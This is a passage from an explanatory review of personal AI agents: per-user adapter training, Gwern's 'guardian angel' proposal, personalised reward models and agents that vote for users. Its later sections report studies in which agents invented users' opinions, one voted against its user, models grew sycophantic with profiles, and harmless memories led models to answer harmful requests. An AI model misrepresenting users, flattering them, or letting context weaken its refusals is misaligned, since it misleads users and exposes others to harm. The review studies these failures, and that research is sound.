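The first part is high when the response is less likely under the adapter than under the base model, which suggests that the user has done something new. The second part lowers the score of text that is improbable even under the base model, such as garbled messages. If α is 0.1, an invitation to Dana with an average log-probability per token of −2.0 under the base model and −2.5 under the adapter scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A typical invitation to the old group, with log-probabilities of −2.0 and −1.2, scores −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0. The system trains on the highest-scoring records, so it would choose the invitation to Dana.

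After each round of training, the system stores the examples that the adapter still predicts badly. When a new request resembles one of them, the model calculates next-word probabilities with and without the stored text, and the system mixes the two sets. The system can therefore retain old details even if training never encodes them in the weights.

Kim and Kim tested this on abstracts by 100 researchers and reviews by 100 customers, dividing each person's history into five periods. On reviews, the system's word-overlap score was 18 per cent higher than with ordinary retrieval and 16 per cent higher than with the best earlier method for continual training. Training on selected records worked 8 per cent better than training on everything. Combining the adapter with stored text again worked best, improving results by up to 23 per cent over the adapter alone.

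The score measures how unexpected a message is, though, not whether the change will last. Ruth's messages about flats in Leeds were well written and unlike anything she usually sends. The system might well select them, and the false idea that she is moving could then affect her adapter as well as her memory.

Learning can be fast when the user's preferences are consistent. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, continued training during the conversations. The model started level with its comparison model, then won more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95 per cent after 200. In a longer run, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences over 1,500 interactions, and the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. This run does not show what happens when a new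 preference contradicts an old one. *ProTTT* (2026) also treats small weight updates as a form of memory. It trains the model in advance so that updates from a user's text capture information useful across different tasks.

### The Guardian Angels proposal

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern (2025) proposes taking continual training much further. A guardian angel would be a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences, instead of a helpful assistant for everyone. It would do most of that person's routine work, supervise other agents and screen messages for fraud, leaving the person mainly to decide what was worth doing.

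Gwern's main complaint about current assistants is that their weights stay fixed. A user can spend an hour correcting one, and the same mistake may return in the next session. A guardian angel would train on new text as it arrived, including every correction, and mix in a little old data to prevent forgetting. It would also paraphrase the user's documents, write questions and commentary about them, and train on the results, because a model trained on only one statement of a fact often fails to use it in a different setting.

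The other half of the plan is to ask the user good questions, because everyday records are repetitive and give little evidence of how someone would handle an unusual choice. Gwern suggests running several versions of the model and asking the user about cases where their predictions disagree. The system could also draft many possible questions, write several plausible answers to each, and pick a question whose answer it can't predict. It would then train on the user's reply. Over time, the questions should dwindle to a few difficult ones a day.

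Gwern claims that this "weakly solves the principal-agent problem". The problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a long wait for a better price. A model with the same preferences as its user would not have this conflict, and it could ask the user when it was unsure of those preferences. Gwern accepts that the method would not solve AI alignment in general, but thinks it could let a model do more than 99 per cent of its work without supervision.

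The argument depends first on how closely a model can emulate someone. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained rank-8 adapters on one scientist's papers to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in that person's style. AI judges scored the results 22 per cent lower for sounding like AI. But a classifier trained to separate the scientist's paragraphs from AI paraphrases gave them only a 51 to 53 per cent chance of being the scientist's, and on measures such as sentence length and punctuation, they were hardly any closer to the scientist's real style.

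That attempt covered one author, with 414 paragraphs of training material and no questions. Gwern plans a prototype with a larger model and about a gigabyte of personal text, including more than a million chat messages. It could do much better, but there are no results yet, so close emulation remains a hope. The adapter studies don't show whether it is possible either, because they mostly measure whether a model can predict a rating or reproduce someone's words. A model could do both well and still misjudge what that person values.

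Even an accurate imitation would copy habits the user dislikes, such as answering email at midnight. Asking her questions or training a personalised reward model could reveal which habits those are, provided she knows what she wants and answers honestly. Gwern cites mathematical results showing that a learner improves quickly when an expert corrects its mistakes. Such results generally compare the learner with the best model it could become. They do not guarantee that this model is good enough or that the expert's corrections are right.

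A more serious gap is that the company operating the agent chooses the base model, runs the training and can change both. If it adjusted the model to favour a business partner's restaurants, the agent would serve someone else even if it emulated Ruth in every other way. Training on her data cannot remove the company's interest in doing this, and her answers to the intimate questions would give it more information to use.

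Gwern proposes changing who controls the system. The proposal calls for a company that does not steer its users, tamper-proof servers running software that users can verify, and an initial price of more than $1,000 a month, paid by users rather than advertisers. It would also remove the developer's rules about tone and content. Fine-tuning can already weaken a model's safety training by accident. The claim is therefore plausible for conflicts that come from misunderstanding the user, but protection in conflicts with the developer would have to come from the company's ownership, contracts and hardware.

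### Whether any product trains weights for each user

Per-user training still appears to be confined to research and small projects. According to their makers, the memory features of Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work by placing text in the context. In mid-2026 Gwern knew of no company offering anything like an acceptable "guardian angel". Augenstein and colleagues at Google still list training with privacy protection for real users as a step towards a production system. Some companies may nevertheless train models per user, since OpenAI's statement that dots learn from feedback could also describe an adapter.

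Some of the technology needed is already available. Android's AICore, which gives apps access to a model on the phone, supports LoRA adapters. Chakravorty trained personal adapters on a single laptop and published the software. Storage is cheap, as the calculation for a million users shows.

Upgrades are a larger practical obstacle, because an adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for. When OpenAI began sending some of the dots' tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra in November, each user with a private adapter would have needed a second one. At 20 seconds each, the time for a 7-billion-parameter model, new adapters for Muse's 10 million users would take about 6.3 years on one machine, or 2.3 days on a thousand. A larger model would take longer. A written profile can move to a new model without any training, and Ruth can read and correct it herself.

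## How agents learn a user's values, and how well

An adapter trained on Ruth's emails can imitate how she writes, but her agent also has to judge what she would approve of in situations the emails do not cover. Researchers usually estimate what someone would approve of from comparisons, in which the person picks one of two answers. When the users are simulated and follow a simple rule, a model can learn the rule from a handful of choices. With real people, personalised models have mostly predicted choices only slightly better than a model that treats everyone alike, and some have done worse.

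### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method gives every answer a reward r and assumes that people tend to pick the answer with the higher one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it.

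Training looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer a direct answer, A, and 40 prefer an answer with caveats, B. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the program maximises

60 log σ(d) + 40 log(1 − σ(d))

This is highest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximises reward then gives everyone A, because A has the higher reward in every case. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, but with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a model that used to give A and B equally often, the best balance of reward and penalty still gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

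The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 people mildly preferred A, each picking it six times out of ten. Giving everyone A would then be reasonable. But if 40 of them always want B, the model fails those same 40 every time. A developer can tell these cases apart only by recording who made each choice.

### Adding a variable for the user

A personalised reward model adds a variable z that describes the user:

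P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

In the simplest case, z has two possible values. Suppose a developer's earlier users chose between a cheaper restaurant and a quieter one. Sixty per cent of them picked the cheaper one nine times out of ten, and the other 40 per cent picked the quieter one just as often. Before Ruth makes any choices, the odds that she belongs to the first group are 1.5 to 1. Each time she picks the cheaper restaurant, the odds rise ninefold, because people in the first group are nine times as likely to do so. The probability that she belongs to that group is 93 per cent after one such choice and 99.9 per cent after three.

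The model learns about Ruth quickly because it has already learned from other people how preferences tend to vary. But its confidence can also rise too quickly. If all three choices were weekday lunches, 99.9 per cent is far too high a confidence for choosing where she will eat with old friends, and observing more lunches would only raise it.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the two groups with a vector, so that users can differ in many ways at once. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons and estimates z, along with how uncertain the estimate is. Another, the decoder, uses z to predict the reward for each answer. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

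E[log P(choices | z)] − β KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when z helps predict the user's choices. The second measures how far the estimate q is from p, the distribution the model starts with before it has any data on the user. The weight β sets how much evidence it takes for the model to treat a user as unusual.

The researchers tested the method on artificial users. They used a public collection of AI answers scored on several qualities to create one user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one. They kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. A shared reward model built on Llama-2-7B was right 47 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would be, since any fixed choice was wrong for one of the users. Adding the user variable raised accuracy to 76 per cent. With four artificial users and the smaller model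 GPT-2, it raised accuracy from 53 to 61 per cent.

In this set-up, two to eight answers were enough to identify a new user's preferences. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed. The tests show that the method can distinguish people who differ in one known respect, but real users don't follow a single rule, and they give many of the same answers.

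### When the model ignores the user

The decoder receives the full text of each answer, so it can often predict fairly well without z. During training, z may then converge to the same uninformative value for everyone, a failure known as posterior collapse. An agent with this fault would still ask Ruth questions and store a vector for her, but it would treat her like everyone else.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this fault in variational preference learning. For each user, they created an opposite who had made the reverse choice every time. A working encoder should place the two far apart, but a collapsed one gave them nearly the same z. To address this, they trained the encoder to reverse the sign of its estimate when all the choices are reversed. On the data with four artificial users, a shared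 Llama-3.1-8B reward model was right 57.4 per cent of the time, the original method 57.1 per cent and the modified one 62.2 per cent. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that training the original method also failed on two simulated control tasks, when the encoder began to produce invalid numbers.

Other successors use a simpler structure. They learn a small set of scoring functions φ that all users share, and give each user a set of weights w:

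r(c, y) = w₁φ₁(c, y) + w₂φ₂(c, y) + … + w_K φ_K(c, y)

Suppose one function scores restaurants for price and another for quiet. The loud restaurant gets 9 for price and 2 for quiet, and the quiet one gets 4 and 9. With weights of 0.7 for price and 0.3 for quiet, the loud one wins by 6.9 to 5.5. If Ruth's weights are reversed, the quiet one wins by 7.5 to 4.1. *LoRe* (2025) combines scores in this way, and needs to learn only the weights for each new user.

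*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. Ten to twenty answers are enough to estimate them. Human participants preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. This is one of the better results with real users, but it measures which answers people liked, and an agent also has to decide what to do for them.

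Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine shared scoring functions with an estimate of uncertainty. Each comparison i suggests a position μᵢ for the user, with variance σᵢ², and the system averages them as

μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Clearer evidence therefore gets more weight. If one comparison gives an estimate of 0.8 with a variance of 0.1 and another gives 0.2 with a variance of 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.68. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two answers a user preferred.

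| Data | Shared model | Variational preference learning | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM: artificial users with very different preferences | 90.4% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR: people comparing summaries, larger training set | 60.9% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM: people rating AI answers | 60.1% | 59.2% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, the new method gets 17 more choices right per thousand than a model with no information about the user. Its confidence estimates improved more, with the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This would help an agent decide when to ask the user instead of guessing.

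### Why real users are harder to predict

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a harder test from real conversations in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. They kept only the 854 users with at least five comparisons each, and only pairs of answers on which AI judges disagreed. On PRISM, a shared reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B predicted 64.3 per cent of choices, compared with 58.2 per cent for variational preference learning. The shared model had an advantage because it could train on the full, unfiltered collections. A developer would have the same advantage, since it holds far more data about its users in general than about any one of them.

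The paper's system writes a description of each user from their past choices and picks out the most informative examples. Adding the descriptions to the shared model changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less, within the margin of error. The descriptions helped more when the model had no special training. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, past choices raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4 to 57.8 per cent. They were better evidence of a person's preferences than demographic details such as age and nationality, which gave 53.9 per cent.

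Personalised models have a clearer lead on another benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). For each question, an AI model wrote two answers, one that met the user's particular requirements and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated both as good answers in general, but gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the second about 1.5. On questions about lifestyle, variational preference learning scored 67.3 per cent, against 57.5 for a shared model trained on the same data. On the arts, it did slightly worse than the shared model.

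Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in any category, at 75.9 per cent. The researchers did not show the general models the users' profiles by default, so the score measures how well a model can do using general good judgement without knowing the user. It isn't an upper limit for personal agents. The researchers also found that reward models trained without profiles did worse when a raw profile was added to the context.

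Many new methods have not yet been tested on real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), for example, tests personalised reward models on three benchmarks, all with artificial users.

### What a choice reveals about someone's values

Ruth enjoys travel, says that people should fly less, and took four flights last year to see her sister abroad. If she thought about it, she might decide to keep flying to see family but give up weekend breaks. These facts are evidence, in order, of her tastes, her stated moral views, her choices and her reflective values (the ones she would endorse after careful thought). An agent that learned from her bookings would book the next flight, while one that learned from her opinions might book a two-day train journey instead.

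Each source of data leaves something out. Ruth can express an opinion without giving anything up, so it doesn't show how much money or time she would sacrifice for it. A booking does show what she gave up, but it also depends on her budget, her diary and whether she knew about the train. Her choice between two AI answers may reveal only a taste. Ryan and colleagues point out that people rarely explain such choices, so a researcher can't easily tell whether someone picked an answer for its content or its tone.

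The word "preference" can refer to different kinds of evidence, which is easy to miss. In one experiment, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) labels an answer as preferred if its wording overlaps more with text the user wrote. Its system matched variational preference learning on these labels without any comparisons from the user. This is a sensible way to imitate someone's style, but a person who writes short, blunt emails may not want short, blunt medical advice.

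Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish adapting to a user's values or ideology from adapting to narrower preferences about length, formality and technical detail. Personalised reward models have mostly shown that they can adapt to these narrower preferences. Their later article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), does not claim that users would, on reflection, endorse what a personalised model does, particularly if it learns from behaviour the user never meant as an instruction.

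Measuring reflective values would require asking people again after they had learned the facts, heard objections and had time to think. Their new answers might still depend on which objections they heard. None of the benchmarks above includes such answers, so a high score does not show that a model has learned the values a person would hold after reflection.

### Agents that answer and vote for a person

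A model that tries to answer as a particular person would is often called a digital twin. A fair test has to compare it with something that ignores the person, because a vague description can fit almost anyone. Ryan and colleagues made this comparison for the user descriptions their system wrote. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each description strongly matched a user's own one- or two-sentence statement, from the PRISM dataset, of what they most wanted from an AI model. With the largest model, 56 per cent of the descriptions matched the right person and about 46 per cent matched a person chosen at random, so most of the apparent success would have occurred with the wrong user.

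*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a test in Andrew Hall's class at Stanford of whether agents would make the same decisions as their users. Thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the votes were for. Later, each student spent a class session explaining their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The software saved the answers in a file and placed it in the agent's context, without changing the model's weights. The agents then voted on the same proposals and matched their students 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip.

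A coin flip is an easy baseline to beat. If 65 per cent of the students had taken the same side on a typical proposal, a program that predicted the majority vote for every student would have been right 65 per cent of the time without knowing anything about them individually. The article does not report a comparison with this baseline.

Two agents matched all ten votes. The article puts the odds of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. But the agents did better than coin flips on average, and if all 30 had an independent 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur in about one in 38 classes. The two perfect scores suggest that those students may have found a better method, which a repeat with new proposals would test.

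Both students had pushed the agent towards difficult questions. One noticed that it kept asking about labour and inequality, which she had already explained, and told it to ask ten questions that she would find hard. It then moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions and told the agent to argue with his replies. This resembles Gwern's proposal to ask a user about the cases a model can't predict, though here the students directed much of the questioning themselves.

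A week later, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to trade for votes, and the students could only watch. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared least about and spent the proceeds on the other two, which the student thought he would have wanted. Another voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents paid for votes they already had.

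The interviews had mostly recorded which side a student took, but an agent that bargains also needs a measure of how much each issue matters to the student. With a reward model, the sign of r(A) − r(B) is enough to cast a vote, but a trade depends on how large that difference is compared with the differences on other issues. Ruth's agent would face the same problem if it had to choose between a cheaper restaurant and a date when all her friends were free.

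Agents can also misrepresent their users by making things up. In a residential trial, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* found that agents invented personal details and attributed ideas to their users that the users had never expressed. The agents wrote 469 public posts in a forum where they debated a constitution for the village. Someone reading a post can't easily tell whether an unusual opinion is the user's own or the agent's invention. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that deliberate for their users on a much larger scale, which would make such errors matter more.

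The students' most basic difficulty was that they often didn't know what they thought. One asked his agent what it had assumed about him, and it replied that he wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to restrict them. He had never put it that way, but he agreed. At other times, the class felt that Claude was doing the thinking for them. These two outcomes look the same from the outside, because in both the agent proposes a principle and the user accepts it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check whether the user still held the principle after hearing a good case against it.

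### Individual or aggregated values

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues argue that a shared model already reflects particular people's values. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the human feedback, and in an Anthropic project, about 20 workers supplied 80 per cent. Those projects are several years old, but any developer with a single reward model must still decide whose judgements to include and how much weight to give each one.

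*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the fullest case against training models on average preferences. The example of direct answers and caveats comes from this paper, which argues that training on the average treats the minority's disagreement as noise. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem does not apply directly to reward models, as the paper acknowledges, but training them on combined preferences still involves a value judgement, because any rule for combining people's preferences favours some over others.

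Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That would be true if the model always predicted correctly what each person wanted, but its mistakes can leave some people worse off. Suppose 60 out of 100 users want A and 40 want B. A shared model that gives everyone A satisfies 60. A personalised model that is right 62 per cent of the time for both groups satisfies 62, about 37 from the majority and 25 from the minority. About 23 people in the majority who got what they wanted from the shared model no longer do. At 95 per cent accuracy, only three people would lose out, and 38 of the minority would gain.

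Personalisation may still be fairer in the first case, because the errors no longer all fall on the same group. A developer could also reduce the losses by keeping the shared default until it had strong evidence about a user, or by letting people state what they want. Gârbacea supports the broader claim with gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, but these results, like those of the adapter studies, are weak evidence of whether a model has learned a user's values.

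Supporters of shared standards also object that if every user's agent behaves differently, outsiders will find it harder to audit the product or hold the developer responsible. Gârbacea replies that a developer can vary style and emphasis while keeping the same rules on accuracy and safety. This concedes a good deal, because it drops the demand for individual values in every part of the system. Gârbacea also accepts that personalisation could trap users in their current opinions, and that a model trained to please one person may learn to flatter them.

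The 2024 article by Kirk and colleagues pairs many of the benefits of personalisation with a corresponding risk. This table condenses their taxonomy.

| Who is affected | Possible benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Faster help with fewer instructions | Unpaid work in giving feedback |
| The user | More useful answers | Dependence on the system |
| The user | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of existing biases |
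| The user | More control over the technology | Profiling and crude assumptions about identity |
| The user | Empathy and companionship | Unhealthy attachment and disclosure of secrets |
| Society | Better service for neglected groups | Exclusion of people who cannot afford it |
| Society | Representation of more points of view | Polarisation |
| Society | Wider participation in design | Fraud, propaganda and other malicious use |
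| Society | Higher productivity | Lost jobs |

The taxonomy also includes privacy and environmental harms, which have no matching benefit. It does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and it predates agents like Muse. Its main use is to show that several of the harms come from personalisation that works. For example, a system that fits Ruth's values closely is more likely to confirm her biases than one that fits them poorly.

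### Who sets the bounds

Kirk and colleagues want users to choose freely within limits set by law and by companies. The law rules out material such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user or company wants. Each company then adds its own restrictions, which users cannot override. One company might allow a model with far-left or far-right views, for example, while another permits only centrist views. The user decides what remains, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers.

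Gârbacea would limit personalisation according to whom it affects. Users could choose tone, format and level of detail, because these choices mainly affect them. Facts, safety information and anything that could harm other people should be the same for everyone. For political, moral and emotionally charged subjects, which fall in between, Gârbacea calls for transparency, user control and active steps against reinforcing harmful patterns. Both proposals accept personal values within limits, and differ mainly in how they set those limits.

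Gârbacea's line is harder to apply to agents. A chatbot's tone affects only Ruth when it answers her question, but when her agent negotiates with a letting agent or invites friends to dinner, its tone and priorities affect them too. If Ruth values a bargain above everything, her agent might press a small business much harder than she would in person. A rule against personalising anything that affects others would leave almost nothing to personalise, so someone has to decide which effects are acceptable.

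At present, developers make most of those decisions, and their rules differ. Claude's users can let it remember sensitive subjects but not government ID numbers. The limits a dot's owner sets operate alongside OpenAI's own monitoring. In both cases, the user chooses within limits the company set. These rules cover memory and permissions, and relate to values only indirectly. A user could approve of every setting and still not know which moral views the developer had trained into the base model.

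Kirk and colleagues recognise that a company may draw its boundary for ethical reasons, to suit its community or to make money. Gârbacea wants an open process in which people can contest the rules, with independent audits and a right to correct or delete what a system has learned about them. That would give users some say over the company's tier as well as their own. It would not settle disagreements among users, and a vote on the boundary would still let a majority decide for a minority. But the minority would know the rule and could argue for changing it, which it cannot do when the rule is an average hidden in a reward model.

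## How knowing the user can distort an agent's answers and weaken its refusals

Accurate personal information can make an agent's answers worse. In tests, models with access to a user's profile mentioned irrelevant private facts, left out useful options and sided with the user more often. Harmless memories also made some models more likely to answer harmful requests. But the same kind of information can make advice safer for a vulnerable person.

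### Personal facts in answers that do not need them

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 13 models answer the same questions under four conditions: no personal information, a profile, memories from past conversations, and both a profile and memories. The test, PRISK, uses 3,000 questions and scenarios. Each profile lists ten attributes, such as age, job, health and emotional state. The memories are invented conversations that touch on the topic of a question but contain nothing that helps to answer it.

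One question was "What does liquidity mean in finance?" Without a profile, a model might answer as follows (this version is an illustration):

Liquidity is how quickly you can turn something into cash without losing much of its value. Money in a current account is very liquid, and a house is not.

The profile described an anxious 23-year-old teacher's aide who had inherited a little money from a grandparent. With that profile in its context, Gemini 2.5 Pro included this in its answer:

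> First, I'm sorry to hear about the loss of your grandparent.

The answer also explained why liquidity mattered for the inheritance. The AI model that judged the answers marked this one down for irrelevant personal details. That verdict is debatable, since someone who has just inherited money may be asking for that reason. In one of the clearer cases, a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly and then compared GDP to crime statistics.

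The judge's scores ran from 0, for heavy use of irrelevant facts, to 100, for none. The average fell from 99.9 with no personal information to 54.0 with a profile and memories. Models differed widely, from 96.5 for GPT-5.4 mini to 15.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly all of the drop came from the profile, as memories alone lowered the average only to 95.4. A likely reason is that the profile was always in the context, while the software first checked whether a question called for a memory search. A product that adds a summary of the user to every request may therefore use more irrelevant facts than one that searches memories only when necessary.

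On standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge, adding a user's profile lowered accuracy by as much as 4.3 percentage points. But it is fairly easy to stop a model from using irrelevant personal facts. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether it needed the personal information before answering raised its score from 21.5 to 81.0.

### Useful options that disappear

A user can see an irrelevant remark, but not an option that the agent left out. To measure such omissions, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. They pooled the options that models suggested to all the users and had a model mark which ones would be useful to each person. If A is the set of useful options and C is the set in the answers, the score is

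|C ∩ A| / |A|

For example, one user had 16 useful options and the answers included seven, a score of 44 per cent. The average across all models fell from 81.3 per cent with no personal information to 39.6 per cent with a profile and memories. Memories alone also lowered the average, to 55.0 per cent.

Some omissions followed stereotypes. When users asked how to earn extra income, the answers steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks. Women saw more suggestions about selling crafts and fewer about well-paid careers, and people in poor health were less likely to see consulting suggested. These patterns come from a single question, so they show that such omissions can happen but not how often.

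The score sometimes penalises an agent for leaving out options, even when a good adviser would do the same. For one question, all 13 options counted as useful for each of five sample users, so a short, well-chosen answer would have scored badly. The overall drop therefore partly reflects shorter lists. That does not excuse the pattern for women, since being a woman does not make a well-paid career less useful.

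People who rated the answers hardly noticed the loss, giving them an average of 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness without personal information and 4.3 with a profile and memories. Ruth would have even less to go on, because her agent often shows her only the restaurant it has booked. If she accepts, that becomes new evidence of her taste, much as her monthly gym membership seemed to confirm that she was moving. Telling the model to think first helped much less here, raising GPT-5.4 mini's score from 39.1 to 45.4 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent without personal information.

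### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can mean approving of what the user did or adopting the user's opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested for both using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each.

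The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum. In each, the narrator asked whether they had been wrong, and the forum's members had decided that they had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the narrator's part. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points.

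| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Knowledge of the user does not seem to be the main cause, since conversations unrelated to any student still raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference in the two models where the researchers could check.

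How closely a model adopted the user's opinions did depend on what it knew about the user. Two of the models wrote explanations of US policies with and without access to the students' conversations, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their political views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer than when it had inferred nothing. A personal agent that reads someone's messages for years could learn far more about their politics than these models did in two weeks.

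PRISK's profiles stated the user's opinion outright, and the effect was much larger. One user, who thought German idealism was deliberately obscure, asked for an assessment of Hegel. GPT-5.4's main point was that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog", which it said followed from the user's stated preference. On a scale where 100 means as balanced as an answer to a stranger, the average score fell from 86.9 to 25.3 with a profile and memories. When the researchers reversed the preferences in the profiles, 94.8 per cent of the answers switched to the opposite side, which is strong evidence that the stated preference caused the slant.

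Six people checked a sample of 102 decisions by the AI judge across the three parts of PRISK, and agreed with 84 to 90 per cent of them on average. As before, telling the model to think first helped only partly. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's balance score from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when the model had no personal information.

GPT-5.1's results in the students' test suggest that personal context doesn't have to make a model more flattering. But a developer would have to test each model with realistic profiles, because a test without them could miss most of the problem. The test would also have to cover more than one kind of sycophancy, since OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 readily adopted users' opinions. Personal context can make one user's agent more sycophantic than another's, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model for everyone.

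### How harmless memories excuse harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "intent legitimation", in which harmless memories lead a model to treat a request it would otherwise refuse as legitimate. In the paper's example, an agent remembers that its user enjoys hiking, so it treats a harmful request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. The memory is accurate, and nobody has tampered with it.

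The error resembles a mistake in weighing evidence. The odds that someone has an innocent reason for a request should change like this:

odds with the memory = odds without it × P(memory | innocent) / P(memory | harmful)

Suppose the odds that a user has an innocent reason for a request start at 1 to 4. A memory four times as common among users with innocent reasons as among those who mean harm would make the odds even. But people who mean harm also go hiking, so a memory about hiking should be about equally common in both groups and should barely change the odds. The model seems to treat a memory on a related topic as evidence of good intentions.

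The researchers gave ten invented users long histories of everyday conversation about work, hobbies and plans. They sent the same harmful requests to five models, with and without three retrieved memories, using five memory systems. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
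| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The paper reports these as relative increases of 15.8 to 243.7 per cent. The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose share of safe responses fell from 91 to 69 per cent. A memory system that stored more abstract memories generally reduced safety less than those that kept detailed episodes.

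The topic of the memories mattered more than their number. Adding harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, increased harmful answers mainly for requests related to that theme. In Qwen3-8B, clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests produce different internal activations, and adding memories moved the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones. This result fits the explanation, though it comes from one small model with one memory system.

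Because real users would phrase requests in their own way, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as single sentences that suited each invented user's life, without using tricks. For Qwen3-235B, the new wording sharply raised the rate of harmful answers when the model had memory, but made little difference otherwise. The increase was largest for a user who had lost relatives and friends and relied heavily on the agent for emotional support.

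In the proposed remedy, before answering, the agent looks for memories that might make the request seem acceptable, then adds a reminder not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. With GPT-4o mini, this lowered the share of harmful answers from 28.7 to 19.6 per cent in one memory system, from 28.5 to 19.4 per cent in another and from 29.7 to 24.1 per cent in a third. Usefulness on a test of long-term memory hardly changed in the first two systems, but in the third it fell by 19 per cent on one measure and 37 per cent on another.

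Two of the new rates are lower than the 23.1 per cent for GPT-4o mini without any memory, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general, besides stopping it from misusing memories. The tests used single text requests and agents without tools, on models older than the GPT-6 models that run dots. They did not measure whether an agent would carry out a harmful task as readily as it would explain one.

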